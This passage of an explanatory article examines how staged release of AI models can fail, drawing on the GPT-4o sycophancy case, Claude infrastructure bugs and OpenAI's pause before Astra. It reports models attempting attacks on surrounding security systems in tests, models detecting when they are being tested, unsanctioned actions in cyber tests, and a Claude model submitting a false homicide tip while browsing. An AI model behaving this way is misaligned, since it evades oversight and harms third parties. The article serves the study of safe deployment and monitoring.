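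OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline in either explanation, so the case is better evidence about how staged deployment can fail than about racing. The company's blocking safety tests had mostly covered harm by malicious users. Afterwards, it promised that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could also block a launch, even if the only evidence came from testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

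### When users want the old model back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Altman said the next day that paying users would be able to keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for them within days.

These users weren't asking for the faulty April update, which OpenAI had already removed, but their reaction suggests that some faults in a model will be hard to withdraw because users like them. Few people would ask for the return of a browser that crashed, but a person who has spent months talking to an overly agreeable chatbot may find the corrected version cold. A company that fears losing that customer has a reason not to fix the fault.

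### How quickly a small rollout would reveal a fault

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, so 1% of them would be 12 million people. If each gets ten answers a week, that makes 120 million answers. The detection formula then gives these times for a 95% chance that staff will learn of a fault at least once:

| Fault | Answers needed | Time at a 1% rollout |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in 100,000, always recognised | 300,000 | 25 minutes |
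| One answer in 10 million, always recognised | 30 million | 42 hours |
| One answer in 100,000, recognised once in 1,000 times | 300 million | 17.5 days |

Large developers can therefore find rare, obvious faults very quickly, and they need fewer than 1% of users to find many of them. They could start with 0.01%, or 120,000 people, and still expect to see the first fault listed in the table within two days.

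The calculation provides little reassurance about slow harms or unusual conditions, which small stages also miss in ordinary software. A one-week stage won't reveal that a model makes some people dependent on it over three months. Conversations with twelve million people about recipes and homework can't show how the model behaves when it controls a company's payroll.

Anthropic had trouble recognising even common faults in 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another produced odd characters or broken code, and the third made the system select worse responses more often than it should have. The first fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three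 Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

If requests were independent, someone who sent 18 of them in that hour had a 95% chance of encountering the fault. Yet *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) dates the start of the first fault to August 5, and Anthropic did not announce that it had identified all the causes until September 12, 38 days later (*Model output quality*, Anthropic's incident log, 2025). The detection lag was somewhat shorter, because Anthropic had begun investigating before that announcement.

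These were ordinary software faults, not faults in the model's training. They were hard to recognise because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, so users' early complaints looked like normal variation. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms for different people. A developer could detect such faults sooner by sending the same set of questions through the live service every hour and comparing the answers with earlier ones, though this would use computing power and miss faults that the questions didn't trigger.

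### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A developer can't roll back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can keep it, copy it and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can publish a better version but can't make them switch. The developer could reduce the risk by running the model on its own computers for a few months before publishing the weights. This would reveal faults in ordinary use, but not what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

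One developer's open release can also undo the benefits of another's caution. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those models were released with open weights, no later agreement could end public access to its capabilities.

Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further use, but it doesn't undo what the model has already done as an agent, carrying out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. Suppose an agent pays 20,000 invoices a day and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account. If the developer withdraws it after three days, someone still has to trace 60 payments. A faulty chat answer may do no harm if the reader ignores it, but an agent's wrong payment goes out before anyone can check it.

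Staged release also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before release. Limits on public access couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Outside testing carries similar risks. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

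Internal use can cause harm even when the model is old and fairly weak. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives October 7 as the date Anthropic told the police. The 81-day delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it.

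Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so strictly speaking the harm came after release. Months of public use hadn't prevented the incident, because the risk came from giving the model an open-ended task on live websites. A company that monitors only its most capable models would probably miss an incident like this.

### OpenAI's pause before Astra

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach and to the abilities of its next model, Astra, is the clearest recent case of a developer slowing down before release. OpenAI first temporarily halted some training after the breach, which didn't involve Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level could, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without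 human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores for its answers and actions. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company restarted it on August 28 after introducing new safety requirements. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

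Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's safety tests. In a set of attempts to get hacking help past the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In tests designed to tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. At a 91.5% refusal rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and other safeguards to catch such requests. Zero attacks in 100 tests would be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 3%. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly learn to detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

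OpenAI then released Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A day later it began giving access to Business and Pro customers, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). One day is too short to reveal most faults that emerge slowly, or for the first organisations to repair their software. But OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and that restriction lasted beyond the first stage.

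Even this short wait annoyed customers. Altman apologised for the rollout, and OpenAI reset paying users' usage limits as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

OpenAI's pause shows that delay is possible despite competition, but not how long the company would have waited without rivals. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought a temporary pause by one company was far too little and wanted governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous AI.

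### Practices that the cases support

Nobody has measured how many AI incidents better deployment stages would prevent, so the case for changing the stages rests on what went wrong in examples like these and in ordinary software.

Developers should decide in advance what will make them stop. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its internal monitoring in August. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes it harder to keep going and hope for the best, as Knight Capital did. The rule also causes unnecessary interruptions. If there are ten serious false alarms a week and staff can't clear two of them in time, the company will stop work twice that week without needing to.

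A preset limit also can't cover a fault that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI couldn't have set a limit for sycophancy in April 2025 because it had no test for it. Expert testers could fill part of this gap if the company let them hold a release until someone had investigated their concerns. They would sometimes delay a good model, but a delay of a few days would have been worthwhile for GPT-4o.

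Each stage should also have a minimum length. GPT-4o reached everyone in about a day, but its fault took the weekend to become clear. Limiting the release to 1% of users for a week would have kept the other 99% away from the fault during that time. A week-long stage also delays the new model's improvements, including any to safety, for everyone outside it. An urgent repair might justify a shorter stage, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good reason to keep at least a brief one.

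A company that keeps a model at each stage of release for a minimum time may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait. Announcing the model at the first stage would only partly solve this. A minimum time also achieves little if nobody uses the model for the tasks that matter, so the company should require a minimum number of relevant uses too and have someone examine the results.

Developers should also keep an earlier version ready, even though this uses computers that could run the new model. Anthropic's customers benefited from having older models available in June 2026, when they lost access to Fable 5. But an earlier version isn't always safer. Rolling back from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would give users a model that is worse at hacking but that also refused far fewer attempts at misuse in OpenAI's tests.

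Finally, developers should treat internal use as a staged release. They could first run a new model in isolation, then let a few employees use it, and give it access to the internet or important company systems only after it has behaved well under those conditions. The rules should depend on what a model can access as well as how capable it is. OpenAI requires monitoring during training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a similar rule at Anthropic might not have covered the small model that contacted the Philadelphia police.

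OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Tighter controls can also slow safety research, because researchers need access to a model to study it. OpenAI tried to limit this slowdown by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

AISI's tests of Astra suggested that even well-funded monitoring may become less effective as models improve. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would need stronger methods, such as examining a model's internal activity or getting it to write out more of its reasoning.
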